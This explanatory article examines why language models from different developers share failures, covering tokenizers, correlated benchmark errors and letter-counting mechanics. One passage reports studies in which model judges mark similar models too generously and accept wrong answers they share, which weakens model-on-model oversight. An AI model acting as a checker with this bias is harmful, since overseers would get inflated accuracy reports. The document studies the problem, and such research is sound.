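# Shared failures of language models from common tokenizers and architecture

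## What do different language models have in common, and what counts as the same failure?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes what text is likely to follow. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek and many other organisations train their own models, mostly in competition with one another, but these models have tended to fail at the same simple tasks. Many have miscounted the letters in a word or called 9.11 larger than 9.9. Many that were trained on a sentence of the form "A is B" could not answer a question that starts from B. People often use one model to check another's answer, and the check is less useful if both have the same weakness. Following a sentence through a model helps explain why separately trained models might share a weakness.

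### From text to the next token

Before a language model's network computes anything, a fixed program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words. A typical English vocabulary splits the unfinished sentence "The capital of France is" into five tokens, one per word, with each space attached to the word after it. Every token has a number in the vocabulary, and the network receives only those numbers. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual rule of thumb that an English token covers about four characters, or three quarters of a word.

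Most tokenizers come from byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data-compression method from 1994. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to text. The algorithm starts with single characters, counts every adjacent pair in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. The vocabulary contains the starting characters plus one new symbol per merge, so the designer sets its size by choosing the number of merges.

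*A Formal Perspective on Byte-Pair Encoding* (2023) uses the words "picked", "pickled" and "pickles" as a toy example. They have twenty letters between them. The pairs p-i, i-c and c-k each occur three times, more often than any other pair. If ties go to the leftmost pair, the first three merges build "pi", "pic" and "pick". Several pairs now occur twice, among them e-d, and merging that one gives:

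- pick + ed
- pick + l + ed
- pick + l + e + s

That is nine symbols in place of twenty letters, from a vocabulary of twelve (eight different letters and four merges). To split a new word into tokens, the tokenizer breaks it into characters and applies the learned merges in order of priority until none fits, as *BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) describes. With these four merges, "kicked" becomes k + i + c + k + ed, so it shares only the token "ed" with "picked", even though both words contain "ick". Nothing in the number that stands for "pick" indicates that it contains a c, and explanations of why models miscount letters usually start from this fact.

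The network turns each token number into a vector by looking it up in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. A row holds between 768 and 16,384 numbers in the models that Avesani and colleagues describe. Most designs also encode the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of a dozen to more than a hundred layers.

The first is attention, the operation that defines the transformer, the network design behind most of these models. From every vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value, which are themselves shorter vectors. The score between two positions is the dot product of one position's query with the other's key, divided by the square root of their length. A function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and each position receives the weighted average of the values:

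Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Language models add a causal mask, which sets the attention weight of every later position to zero. So the vector at "France" can use information from "The", "capital", "of" and itself, but not from "is". After attention, a feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately, and the result goes to the next layer.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "is" into one score for each entry in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Ideally, "Paris" gets most of the probability. To write longer text, the system picks a token, appends it and runs the whole computation again. A model that generates text this way is called autoregressive.

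Training uses the same computation on text that already exists. The penalty at position t is −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), which is small when the model gave the actual token a high probability, and an optimiser adjusts all the numbers in the network to lower the total penalty. The mask prevents each position from copying the token it is supposed to predict. This long first stage, pretraining, produces a base model. Developers then turn it into an assistant by post-training it on example answers and on ratings from people or other models.

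### What companies copy and what they change

Different language models have almost all of the above in common. Avesani and colleagues list GPT, Gemini, LLaMA and Mistral as families of decoder-only transformers, which generate text token by token under a causal mask. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes the newer Trinity models as decoder-only transformers too, with a BPE vocabulary of 200,000 tokens that Arcee trained itself.

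The *Solar Open Technical Report* (Upstage Solar Team, 2026) compares Upstage's model with gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and finds that the five have exactly one architectural component in common, the activation function in the feed-forward network. But all five are mixture-of-experts transformers, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel feed-forward networks, so the comparison concerns settings within the same basic design. Upstage also chose some of its settings to stay close to other models. It sends each token through 8 of 128 such networks plus one that every token uses, numbers chosen to resemble those of gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.5. Its successor, described in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), differs more, alternating ordinary attention with a linear form that takes less compute and using no positional encoding.

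Tokenizers differ in size and in how they handle numbers. The figures below come from *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), except for the last row, which comes from Upstage.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | How it cuts digits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | groups of up to three |
| Llama-3.2 | 128,256 | groups of up to three |
| Qwen-3 | 151,646 | one at a time |
| Gemma-2 | 256,128 | one at a time |
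| BLOOM | 250,680 | wherever the learned merges fall |
| Solar Open | 196,608 | one at a time |

The grouping rule splits 1337 into 133 and 7, while a tokenizer that separates digits splits it into 1, 3, 3 and 7. Upstage chose single digits because it expected them to improve arithmetic.

The vocabularies are more alike for ordinary English than their sizes suggest. The Upstage team found only small differences between tokenizers in how much English text fits into a token, and attributed this to every tokenizer already covering the most frequent words well. Two companies that build their vocabularies independently will therefore probably hide the letters of many of the same common words from their models. Some models even share a tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues note that Meta reused the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-2 for its OPT models.

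Models also differ in training data and post-training, though outsiders can seldom see by how much. Even so, a developer's training data can come partly from other developers' models. Of the roughly 20 trillion tokens used to train Solar Open, 4.5 trillion were synthetic text that Upstage generated with other organisations' open models.

### Three ways of being wrong together

Because language models share so many parts, we should expect some overlap in their mistakes, but the cases where they all get something wrong don't all have the same explanation.

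Sometimes models all answer a question wrongly, but each gives a different answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each model produced a different plausible but incorrect title and a different date (2002, 2005 and 2007), while the dissertation is from 2001. A user who compared these answers would at least have noticed that something was wrong.

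In an identical failure, models give the same wrong answer to the same question, so there is no disagreement to warn of the error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions whose outcomes were already settled. Each error has a sign, so a model that gives an 80% chance to an event that never happens is off by +0.8. The three models tended to miss on the same questions and in the same direction, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Some outcomes had probably leaked into the training data, so these figures may be distorted.

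Two models can also fail identically by chance. A four-option question has three wrong options, so two models that err at random will pick the same one a third of the time, and on a yes-or-no question two wrong models always agree. Two models are much less likely to invent the same dissertation title by chance. Error agreement, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, therefore means little unless it is compared with the rate expected by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures agreement only on questions where both models err, so shared correct answers don't inflate the figure. It also acknowledges a problem that counting agreement can't solve. Some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, and two competent models may both choose the closest one without sharing any particular defect.

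Models that fail in the same way can also do so for the same internal reason, but this is much harder to establish. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) examined models that miscount how often a word occurs in a list. Two Llama models and one Qwen model contained the information needed for the right count, but a feed-forward network in a late layer wrote something else into the answer. The paper places the responsible layers at 85–93% of the way through each model, although one of the two layers it names in the larger Llama is at 78.5%. The similar depth suggests, but does not prove, that the layers compute the same thing. In another model, with 36 layers, attention picked out the odd word (a banana among apples) but the count was still wrong, so the fault was at a different stage.

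Models can also make errors that look the same in the output but have different causes. When Gemma and Qwen make sign errors in algebra, both show an early lean towards writing a minus sign. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) traced this lean to different places in the two models. In Qwen it appears at the first layer and looks like a lookup from the token table. In Gemma-3-27B it appears around layers 8 to 13 and comes from copying minus signs that the model has recently written. The lean in Gemma measured +16.6 when there was a literal minus within five characters, and only +2 to +6 after a closing brace. The Gemma test used 37 cases. Later layers also influence the final sign, so the early lean is only one stage of the error.

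### Where an identical failure could come from

The tokenizer is a likely cause of any failure that involves letters or digits. If two tokenizers discard the same detail, neither network receives it, however different the networks are.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that in long repetitive tasks such as arithmetic, small inaccuracies in the transformer's attention mechanism add up until they cross a threshold and the model outputs the wrong token. Their formula predicts accuracy from the complexity of the task using two parameters, roughly a noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens. It fitted Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 well on a variety of tasks, with some deviations. This is indirect evidence for their explanation, because the formula could fit a model's accuracy even if the noise arose outside attention.

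The training objective could also cause errors, even with perfect data and regardless of architecture. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model's error rate is at least about twice the error rate it would have if used to judge whether statements are valid, minus two correction terms that are usually small. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays have no pattern to learn, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Their proof does not depend on next-word prediction or on transformers, but it does not predict which wrong answers a model will give. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for one person's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates. Models that share this cause of error can therefore still disagree when many wrong answers are possible.

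Training data can more directly explain why models choose a particular wrong answer, because models that learn from the same public web also learn its misconceptions. Post-training may also make models more alike. Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". Every company that tunes for benchmarks therefore rewards its model for guessing. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* lists overlapping data, similar human-feedback training and similar architecture as possible reasons for the correlated forecasts it reports, but doesn't separate their effects.

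One possible cause of shared errors lies outside the models, in the format of the test. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models got right or wrong together. The largest pattern beyond general skill was a preference for certain answer letters. The pattern followed the letter when Ali rotated the options, and it depended heavily on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B. It could easily have been mistaken for missing knowledge.

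A shared error does little to narrow this list of possible causes, because models that share the error usually share most of the list as well. Comparing models that differ doesn't settle much either. Qwen 3 and Llama 3 split digits differently, but they also differ in data, length of training and architecture, and Altıntaş and colleagues warn against attributing any gap between them to the tokenizer. Causes can also combine. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct called 9.11 larger than 9.8 every time under its official chat format, and never in 1,000 trials with a plainer prompt. The tokenizer, weights and training data were the same under both formats, so none of them is enough to produce that error without the right prompt.

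The better evidence comes from matched comparisons, experiments that change one part of a model and hold the rest fixed. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters with the same architecture, data sources and starting values, but different tokenizers. Even this does not isolate the tokenizer completely, because the models saw different amounts of text. Each trained on 100 billion tokens, which was about 100 GB of text for the model that reads raw bytes and 471 GB for the one with Gemma-2's vocabulary. Training every model on the same documents avoids this difference, but the models can still differ in size. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) analysed a 24-layer network that another researcher had trained this way with 85 tokenizers. The parameter count ranged from 0.98 to 1.60 billion because a larger vocabulary needs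 a larger embedding table.

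## How often do different models give the same wrong answer?

Surveys of existing models can show how common identical failures are, but they can't isolate a cause the way a matched comparison can. Several groups have measured error agreement among dozens or hundreds of models on the same multiple-choice questions. Their conclusions depend heavily on how much agreement the researchers expect from unrelated models.

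### Scoring a pair of models

Suppose two models answer ten questions with four options each:

| Questions | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | right | right |
| 5 | right | wrong |
| 6 | wrong | right |
| 7–9 | wrong | wrong, same option |
| 10 | wrong | wrong, different option |

Both models err on questions 7 to 10 and choose the same option on three of those four, so their error agreement is 75%. With k options, the chance level is 1/(k − 1), or 33% for the four options here. The chance-corrected score is the excess over the chance level divided by the largest possible excess: (0.75 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.63. A score of 0 means agreement at the chance level, and 1 means the models always choose the same wrong option when both err.

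This calculation ignores the models' tendency to fail on the same questions. Each is wrong half the time, so two unrelated models with their accuracy would both be wrong on 2.5 questions out of ten on average, not four. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that takes this into account, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA):

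CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the agreement over all questions, right answers included. "Expected" is the agreement of two imaginary models that have the same accuracies as the real ones, a₁ and a₂, but err independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options:

expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

In the example, the models agree on seven questions out of ten, and the expected agreement is 0.25 + 0.25/3 = 0.33, so CAPA is 0.55. Two models that are each 90% accurate would agree on about 81% of questions by chance. If they actually agreed on 85%, CAPA would be only 0.20, even though their raw agreement would be higher than in the example.

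The full version of CAPA uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its top choice. For each question, Goel and colleagues multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. If only top choices counted, a model that puts 51% on one option and 49% on another would seem to disagree completely with a model that has these numbers reversed.

### What the surveys found

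An early survey, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024), compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of over 12,000 questions from many academic subjects, often with ten options each. For each pair of models, Bradley took the questions both got wrong and calculated how many standard deviations their agreement was above chance. The lowest figure for any pair was 2.97 and the median was 13.15.

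*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, is a larger study. It covers 349 models, mostly open, from a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models, many of them proprietary, from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with at least 12,000 questions from each.

| Leaderboard | Agreement when both models err | Chance level | Pairs above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42.3% | 12.7% | 100% |
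| Helm | 60% | 33.3% | 97.5% |

The researchers also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared these ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the deviations from the researchers' ratings had a correlation of about 0.65.

Bradley's figures suggest a much smaller effect than these. A count of standard deviations grows with the number of questions, so it shows how confident we can be that two models agree more often than chance, not how much more often. A pair with Bradley's median score and median number of shared errors (about 4,600) would exceed chance by only about six percentage points. The Hugging Face models, which answered questions from the same benchmark, exceeded it by almost thirty. It isn't clear why the two results differ so much.

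Some pairs of models agreed far more often than average. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A leaderboard may contain models that are more closely related than their names suggest.

### Accurate models agree more when they err

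Kim and colleagues then used regression to find which pairs of models agree most. On Hugging Face, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and 7.6 points more often if they had the same base architecture. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2.2 points.

Accuracy mattered more on Helm than on Hugging Face. When both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the Helm regression predicts 13.5 points more agreement, with company held fixed. On Hugging Face, the same change adds about 5 points, with company and architecture held fixed. The evidence that accurate models share more errors even when their architectures differ comes from the Hugging Face data, because companies often keep the details of proprietary models secret.

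Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions.

More recent models also make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges that pick the better of two responses, so two wrong judges always agree. The average correlation between errors was 0.42 for leading models from different companies, 0.40 for different Gemini models, and only 0.07 for a leading model and an open-weight one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 also agree on wrong factual statements more often than chance predicts.

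Shared errors distort the results when one model marks another's work. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate Helm model from each company as a judge, and each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on the multiple-choice version of the test, which has a key, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

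### Tempting options and hard questions

The usual estimate of how often models would give the same wrong answer by chance ignores that some wrong options are more plausible than others, and the effect can be large. Suppose a question has four options, two of them absurd. Two models that can rule out the absurd options but don't know the answer will agree whenever both are wrong, because only one wrong option is left.

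*ADAGE* (2026), a benchmark of analogies in several languages, varied how closely the wrong options resembled the right one. In Arabic, near matches accounted for 34.4% of the errors and unrelated options for 26.9%. The gap was wider for more capable models, and it disappeared in Amharic, where the models were close to guessing. Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong could therefore be partly due to better models eliminating bad options, which leaves them fewer wrong answers to choose from.

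People also choose some of these wrong options. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to wrong answers with how often students chose them. For a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the correlation was modest, at 0.35 when the model chose among answer letters and 0.18 when the researchers scored the full text of each answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 15 models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and attributes much of this agreement to attractive wrong answers.

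*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) estimated chance agreement by shuffling each model's wrong answers across questions, which accounts for models' preferences for certain answer letters. It concluded that GPT-4.1 and Claude models still share some of their confident errors, but it compared them on only 46 questions.

Models' errors will also be correlated if they all fail on hard questions and succeed on easy ones, however independently they work. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from both leaderboards using item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty, and predicts a model's chance of success from the two. They applied it to every answer option separately, so the prediction also accounts for how tempting each wrong option is. Most of the excess correlation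 shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative. Nikhil Garg co-wrote both this paper and the survey it revises.

This doesn't show that the models are independent, because the method estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the sample shares a weakness, the questions it affects just look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed to share almost no errors beyond what difficulty explains. The correlation between them appeared only as Jo and colleagues added other companies' models to the sample. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. In the Hugging Face data, however, the models formed two clusters that matched their developers and families more closely than their strengths in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some real similarity,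 but they leave the question open for Helm.

One way to avoid the circularity is to measure difficulty by human performance. *Do Large Language Models have Shared Weaknesses in Medical Question Answering?* tested 16 models on 874 questions from Polish medical licensing exams. Accuracy on individual questions correlated at 0.39 to 0.58 between pairs of models, but only at 0.09 to 0.13 between models and human candidates. Difficulty for humans therefore explains little of the overlap in these models' errors. Goel and colleagues likewise found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

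*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, by Tieman and Markou (2026), is the nearest thing to a replication on current models. They tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6 and a Grok model, on ten benchmarks and asked each question five times. For each pair of models, they take the cases in which at least one is wrong and calculate how often both give the same wrong answer. In the ten-question example, that is three cases out of six, or 50%. They then correct this figure for expected agreement, which they estimate from how often the other 36 models give the same wrong answer when they err on the same questions. If those models agreed a third of the time, the expected figure in the example would be 11% and the corrected score 0.44. If tempting options made them agree 80% of the time, the expected figure would be 27% and the corrected score 0.32.

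Across the real models, the corrected score averages about 0.14, so some excess remains. The baseline can make this score too high or too low. It uses each model's overall error rate and ignores that some questions are harder than others, which probably accounts for part of the 0.14. But it also treats a mistake that all 38 models make as normal, so it would hide the most widely shared blind spots.

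Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to predict which pairs of models fail together. They compressed pairs of ordinary, open-ended responses to measure how much sequential structure two models' texts share, after correcting for byte frequency. The corrected score fell from 0.167 for the most similar models to 0.086 for the least similar. Comparing the responses by meaning showed no such decline.

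### When the answer key is wrong

If a test's answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly can be marked as making the same mistake. Bradley found 160 MMLU-Pro questions on which all 37 models were marked wrong. If the models had picked at random among nine wrong options, the most popular one would have drawn about 23% of them. Its actual share ranged from about that level to 100%. All 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer on one question, and 36 of them did on six more. Six of these seven questions had a wrong key or more than one correct option, though Bradley considers such flaws exceptional in the test as a whole.

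In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models agreed on an answer that didn't match the answer key on about 3% of 198 science questions. After excluding some doubtful cases, the paper puts the true rate of unanimous wrong answers at 2%, or four questions. Such cases can be hard to judge. On one question, all four models answered 1900 kJ/mol and the key had 11.44 kJ/g, which is the same quantity per gram instead of per mole.

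Errors in a benchmark's answer key inflate the measured error agreement between models more as the models improve. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 four-option questions have the wrong key, and that two models err independently and at random. If each gives the true answer to 60% of the questions, they will choose the same option on about 35% of the questions that the key marks wrong for both, close to the 33% expected by chance. If each gives the true answer to 95%, the figure is about 87%, because most of the remaining shared "errors" are correct answers to questions with faulty keys. Faulty keys could therefore produce part of the link between accuracy and error agreement, but probably not all of it, since the figure is only 41% for two models that are each right 75% of the time.

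The résumé task has a similar problem because, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, its human ratings are subjective. When a rater is too generous or too harsh, all the models deviate from the rating in the same direction, so their "errors" become correlated.

### Why the cause stays open

Models' errors remain correlated when questions have no multiple-choice options. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for numerical estimates. On the measures least affected by extreme values, the average correlation between models' errors on individual questions was 0.64 to 0.67. Errors were not detectably more similar among models of the same family. The paper lists similar training text, the construction of the questions and mistakes in the answer key as possible causes, but its data can't distinguish between them.

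The larger surveys have the same limitation, since nearly all their models are transformers that take tokens as input and were trained on overlapping collections of public text. Even the effect of a shared architecture in the Hugging Face regression is ambiguous, because two open models with the same architecture may be modified copies of one base model. They would then also share a tokenizer, training data and many of their weights.

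Goel and colleagues briefly examined Mamba, a state-space model, which carries a fixed-size summary of the text forward instead of attending to all earlier tokens. Their preliminary analysis suggests that changing the architecture in this way may not be enough to make errors more diverse. If this holds up, much of the agreement doesn't require attention. It could still come from shared tokenizers or training data, because a Mamba model can use an ordinary tokenizer and learn from the same web pages as a transformer.

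These surveys also rely mostly on exam questions about academic knowledge and reasoning. Few of those questions depend on the letters inside a word, so the average rate of shared wrong answers across thousands of them could be low even if every model failed at spelling.

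## Why do models miscount the letters in a word?

The best-known letter-counting question is how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". The answer is three, but even the largest language models used to answer two. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, gives the usual explanation that the model never received the word as a sequence of letters. This is true but doesn't fully explain the error, because models learn a good deal about how their tokens are spelled and can still miscount.

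### What the network receives

GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into three tokens: "str", "aw" and "berry". The network receives only each token's ID number, which doesn't show that "str" contains one r and "berry" contains two.

The split also depends on how the word is written. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists variants of "strawberry" with different capitals, spaces and punctuation, and finds that GPT-4's tokenizer uses 22 different tokens for them. After an opening bracket, the first token is "(str" instead of "str". In capitals after an apostrophe, the word becomes 'S + TR + AW + B + ERRY. The model has to learn the spelling of each of these tokens separately. The split also varies between tokenizers. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) reports that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes four tokens in the Fuyu model and nine in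 early Llama models.

### Counting letters without receiving them

A model doesn't need the letters as separate inputs to count them. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, points out that the count for a word is the sum of the counts for its tokens:

count(r, strawberry) = count(r, str) + count(r, aw) + count(r, berry) = 1 + 0 + 2 = 3

Adding up the letter counts of a word's tokens gives the correct total for any letter and any way of splitting the word, provided that joining the tokens gives back the original text. A model could do this with a table that holds one count for each token and letter. With 200,000 tokens and 26 letters, that would be 5.2 million entries, most of them zero, a small table for a network with billions of parameters. The table wouldn't need to record the position of each letter within a token.

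The tokenizer preserves the information needed to count letters, but the model has to learn which letters each token contains. Boman doesn't show that training produces a table of these spellings, and reports no experiments.

Trained models can do a similar kind of addition. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examined how a language model tracks its position along a line of text. The model's token vectors encode each token's length in characters, and attention in the early layers combines these lengths to estimate the number of characters since the last line break. Counting a particular letter would require the same kind of sum, using the number of times that letter appears in each token instead of the token's length.

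A model could therefore miscount because it lacks the table, because it adds the entries incorrectly, or because the correct total has too little influence on its answer.

### How token vectors store spelling

Token vectors contain a lot of spelling information, even though ordinary training never pairs a token with its letters. *Models In a Spelling Bee* (Itzhak and Levy, 2021) found that the token vectors in each of two early transformers, RoBERTa and GPT-2, held enough information to spell up to a third of the model's vocabulary accurately.

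In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) asked four models of about seven billion parameters to spell single tokens of at least five letters, one letter at a time. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.4% of its tokens correctly, and Amber-6.7B spelled 58.9%. Hiraoka and Inui then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict each letter from a token's vector. If a probe succeeds on tokens it was not trained on, the vector must contain some information about that letter.

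In the three models with large vocabularies, the probes identified the first letter more than 80% of the time, but did worse on each later letter. Amber's vectors contained little information even about the first. Deeper layers supply much of the missing information. In LLaMA3-8B, the probes' accuracy on later letters jumps just before the middle of the network. The model therefore reconstructs part of each spelling as it computes, rather than getting the complete spelling from its input vectors. In this experiment, it could do so again for every letter it wrote, but when it must give a count immediately, it has only one pass through the network.

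In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) separated what a model stores about a word from what it works out when asked. They gave 16 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the same words in a question about spelling and in a neutral sentence. Even in the neutral sentence, the word's tokens carried information about its first, last and most frequent letters in every model. About 70% of this information was already present in the token vectors, before the first layer.

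This figure is a share of the information that the probes found, not of the word's full spelling, so it does not have to conflict with Hiraoka and Inui's result. The words could also consist of several tokens, and the last letter of a short final token is probably easier to recover than the last letter of a long word stored as one token.

Larger models had more information about a word's letters at the position where the model has to answer, but only in the later layers. The amount stored with the word itself did not grow reliably with model size. For a word's last letter, the smallest Qwen3 model had less information at the answer position than at the word, while the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 had more. Acharya and colleagues leave open whether the larger models compute something extra or just put the same information into a form that a simple probe can read.

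### Which words cause the errors

If models miscounted letters only because tokens hide them, we might expect the way a tokenizer splits a word to predict whether a model miscounts its letters. Uzan and Pinter (2026) tested this in *CHARBENCH*. They sampled 175,000 strings of four to ten characters and asked seven models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, four kinds of question about them. The models had to reply with only a number.

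| Task | Average accuracy | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Count one letter | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| Count the different letters | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Find a letter's first position | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Find a letter's last position | 32.4% | 63.1% |
| All four | 50.3% | 70.7% |

Counting one letter, the strawberry task, was the easiest of the four tasks. Models did worse when the letter occurred more often, and the number of occurrences had the strongest correlation with success (−0.31 on average). The correlation was −0.21 for word length and only −0.05 for the number of tokens. For GPT-4o, the correlation with the number of tokens was 0.01.

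The link between errors and the true count could mean that each additional occurrence gives the model another chance to miscount. It would also appear if models tended to give low numbers, since a model that always answers "1" is right only when the letter occurs once. Uzan and Pinter found that models do tend to undercount. Mistral-7B's results fit this second explanation, as it answered correctly 71.7% of the time and its errors followed the true count more closely than any other model's (−0.53). If many of the questions concerned letters that occur once, it may have answered some of them correctly without counting.

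Tokenization mattered more when models had to give a letter's position. GPT-4o's accuracy on the position tasks fell as the token containing the letter became longer, with correlations of about −0.25. Boman's sum doesn't help with these tasks because it only adds the letter counts of the tokens. To find a letter's position, a model needs the order of the letters inside the token containing it and the lengths of all the tokens before it.

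Longer words usually have more tokens, so the effects of word length and token count are easy to confuse. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, separated them with a different task, the New York Times Spelling Bee. Players receive seven letters and must find words that use only those letters and include one particular letter. Five of the models were Qwen3 models of different sizes with the same tokenizer, so tokenizer differences could not affect comparisons among them.

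For these models, longer words were harder to find even when the number of tokens was the same (a partial correlation of −0.40). With word length held constant, the number of tokens had no detectable effect (−0.004). However, Tuck and Verma did see a small effect when they compared words of the same length across all their models. The models found 27.1% of five-letter words that were one token and 21.9% of those that were two. The task also requires a model to come up with a word before it can check the letters, and long words may be harder to come up with for reasons unrelated to their letters.

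In another study of letter counting, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026), accuracy fell as the number of tokens in a word rose. But the study didn't separate the number of tokens from word length, so the drop may again be due to length. More tokens don't always make counting harder, either. In the related task of counting items in a list, *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) found that models did better with items that took about four times as many tokens.

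However, tokenization could make all the words in these tests harder and still produce only a weak correlation with the number of tokens. Every model in CharBench and the Spelling Bee study used tokens that usually contain several letters. Splitting "strawberry" into four tokens instead of two changes how many spellings the model must recall, but it has to recall spellings either way.

### Does the model have the right count and then lose it?

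Datta and colleagues examined the internals of models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with two to nine billion parameters. Their 10,000 prompts had the form "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and the correct answers were 1, 2 and 3 equally often. The model had to give the number as its next token. Accuracy was near 33%, the same as guessing randomly among the three numbers. Models tuned to follow instructions reached only about 40%.

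Probes were much more accurate than the models' own answers. In the early layers of Qwen2.5-3B, they were over 90% accurate at predicting how many times a letter occurs in a single token. Accuracy was still above 80% at the last token of a word, where the model could have combined the counts from all the word's tokens, but fell below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Probes could also recover the count when the model went on to give a wrong answer.

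To see where the answer goes wrong, Datta and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into token probabilities to the vectors of earlier layers. They measured the gap between the probability of the model's eventual wrong answer and that of the correct one:

gap = P(answer given) − P(correct answer)

The gap widened sharply in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, both attention and feed-forward networks contributed, while in LLaMA-3.2-3B the effect came almost entirely from the last feed-forward network. Datta and colleagues conclude that these models often compute the correct count internally and then suppress it. Similarly, in the models that miscounted repeated words in a list, a late feed-forward network overrode the count.

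The evidence for suppression is weaker than it sounds. The measurements of the gap in probability between the wrong and correct answers used only questions that the model got wrong, so the wrong answer had to be ahead by the last layer. The gap is bound to be small in earlier layers, where neither number has much probability. It would therefore widen somewhat towards the end in any model whose answer emerges late, even if the correct answer was never ahead.

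In another test, Datta and colleagues copied internal values from a run on one prompt into a run on an altered prompt, then checked whether this moved the model back towards the first prompt's answer. For one attention head near the end of Qwen2.5-3B, copying the values made the correct answer less likely, with a measured effect of 10–15%. This supports the idea that some late components make the correct count less likely. They found no single head that carries letter information to the answer. Many heads seem to carry a little of it, which may explain why some is lost on the way.

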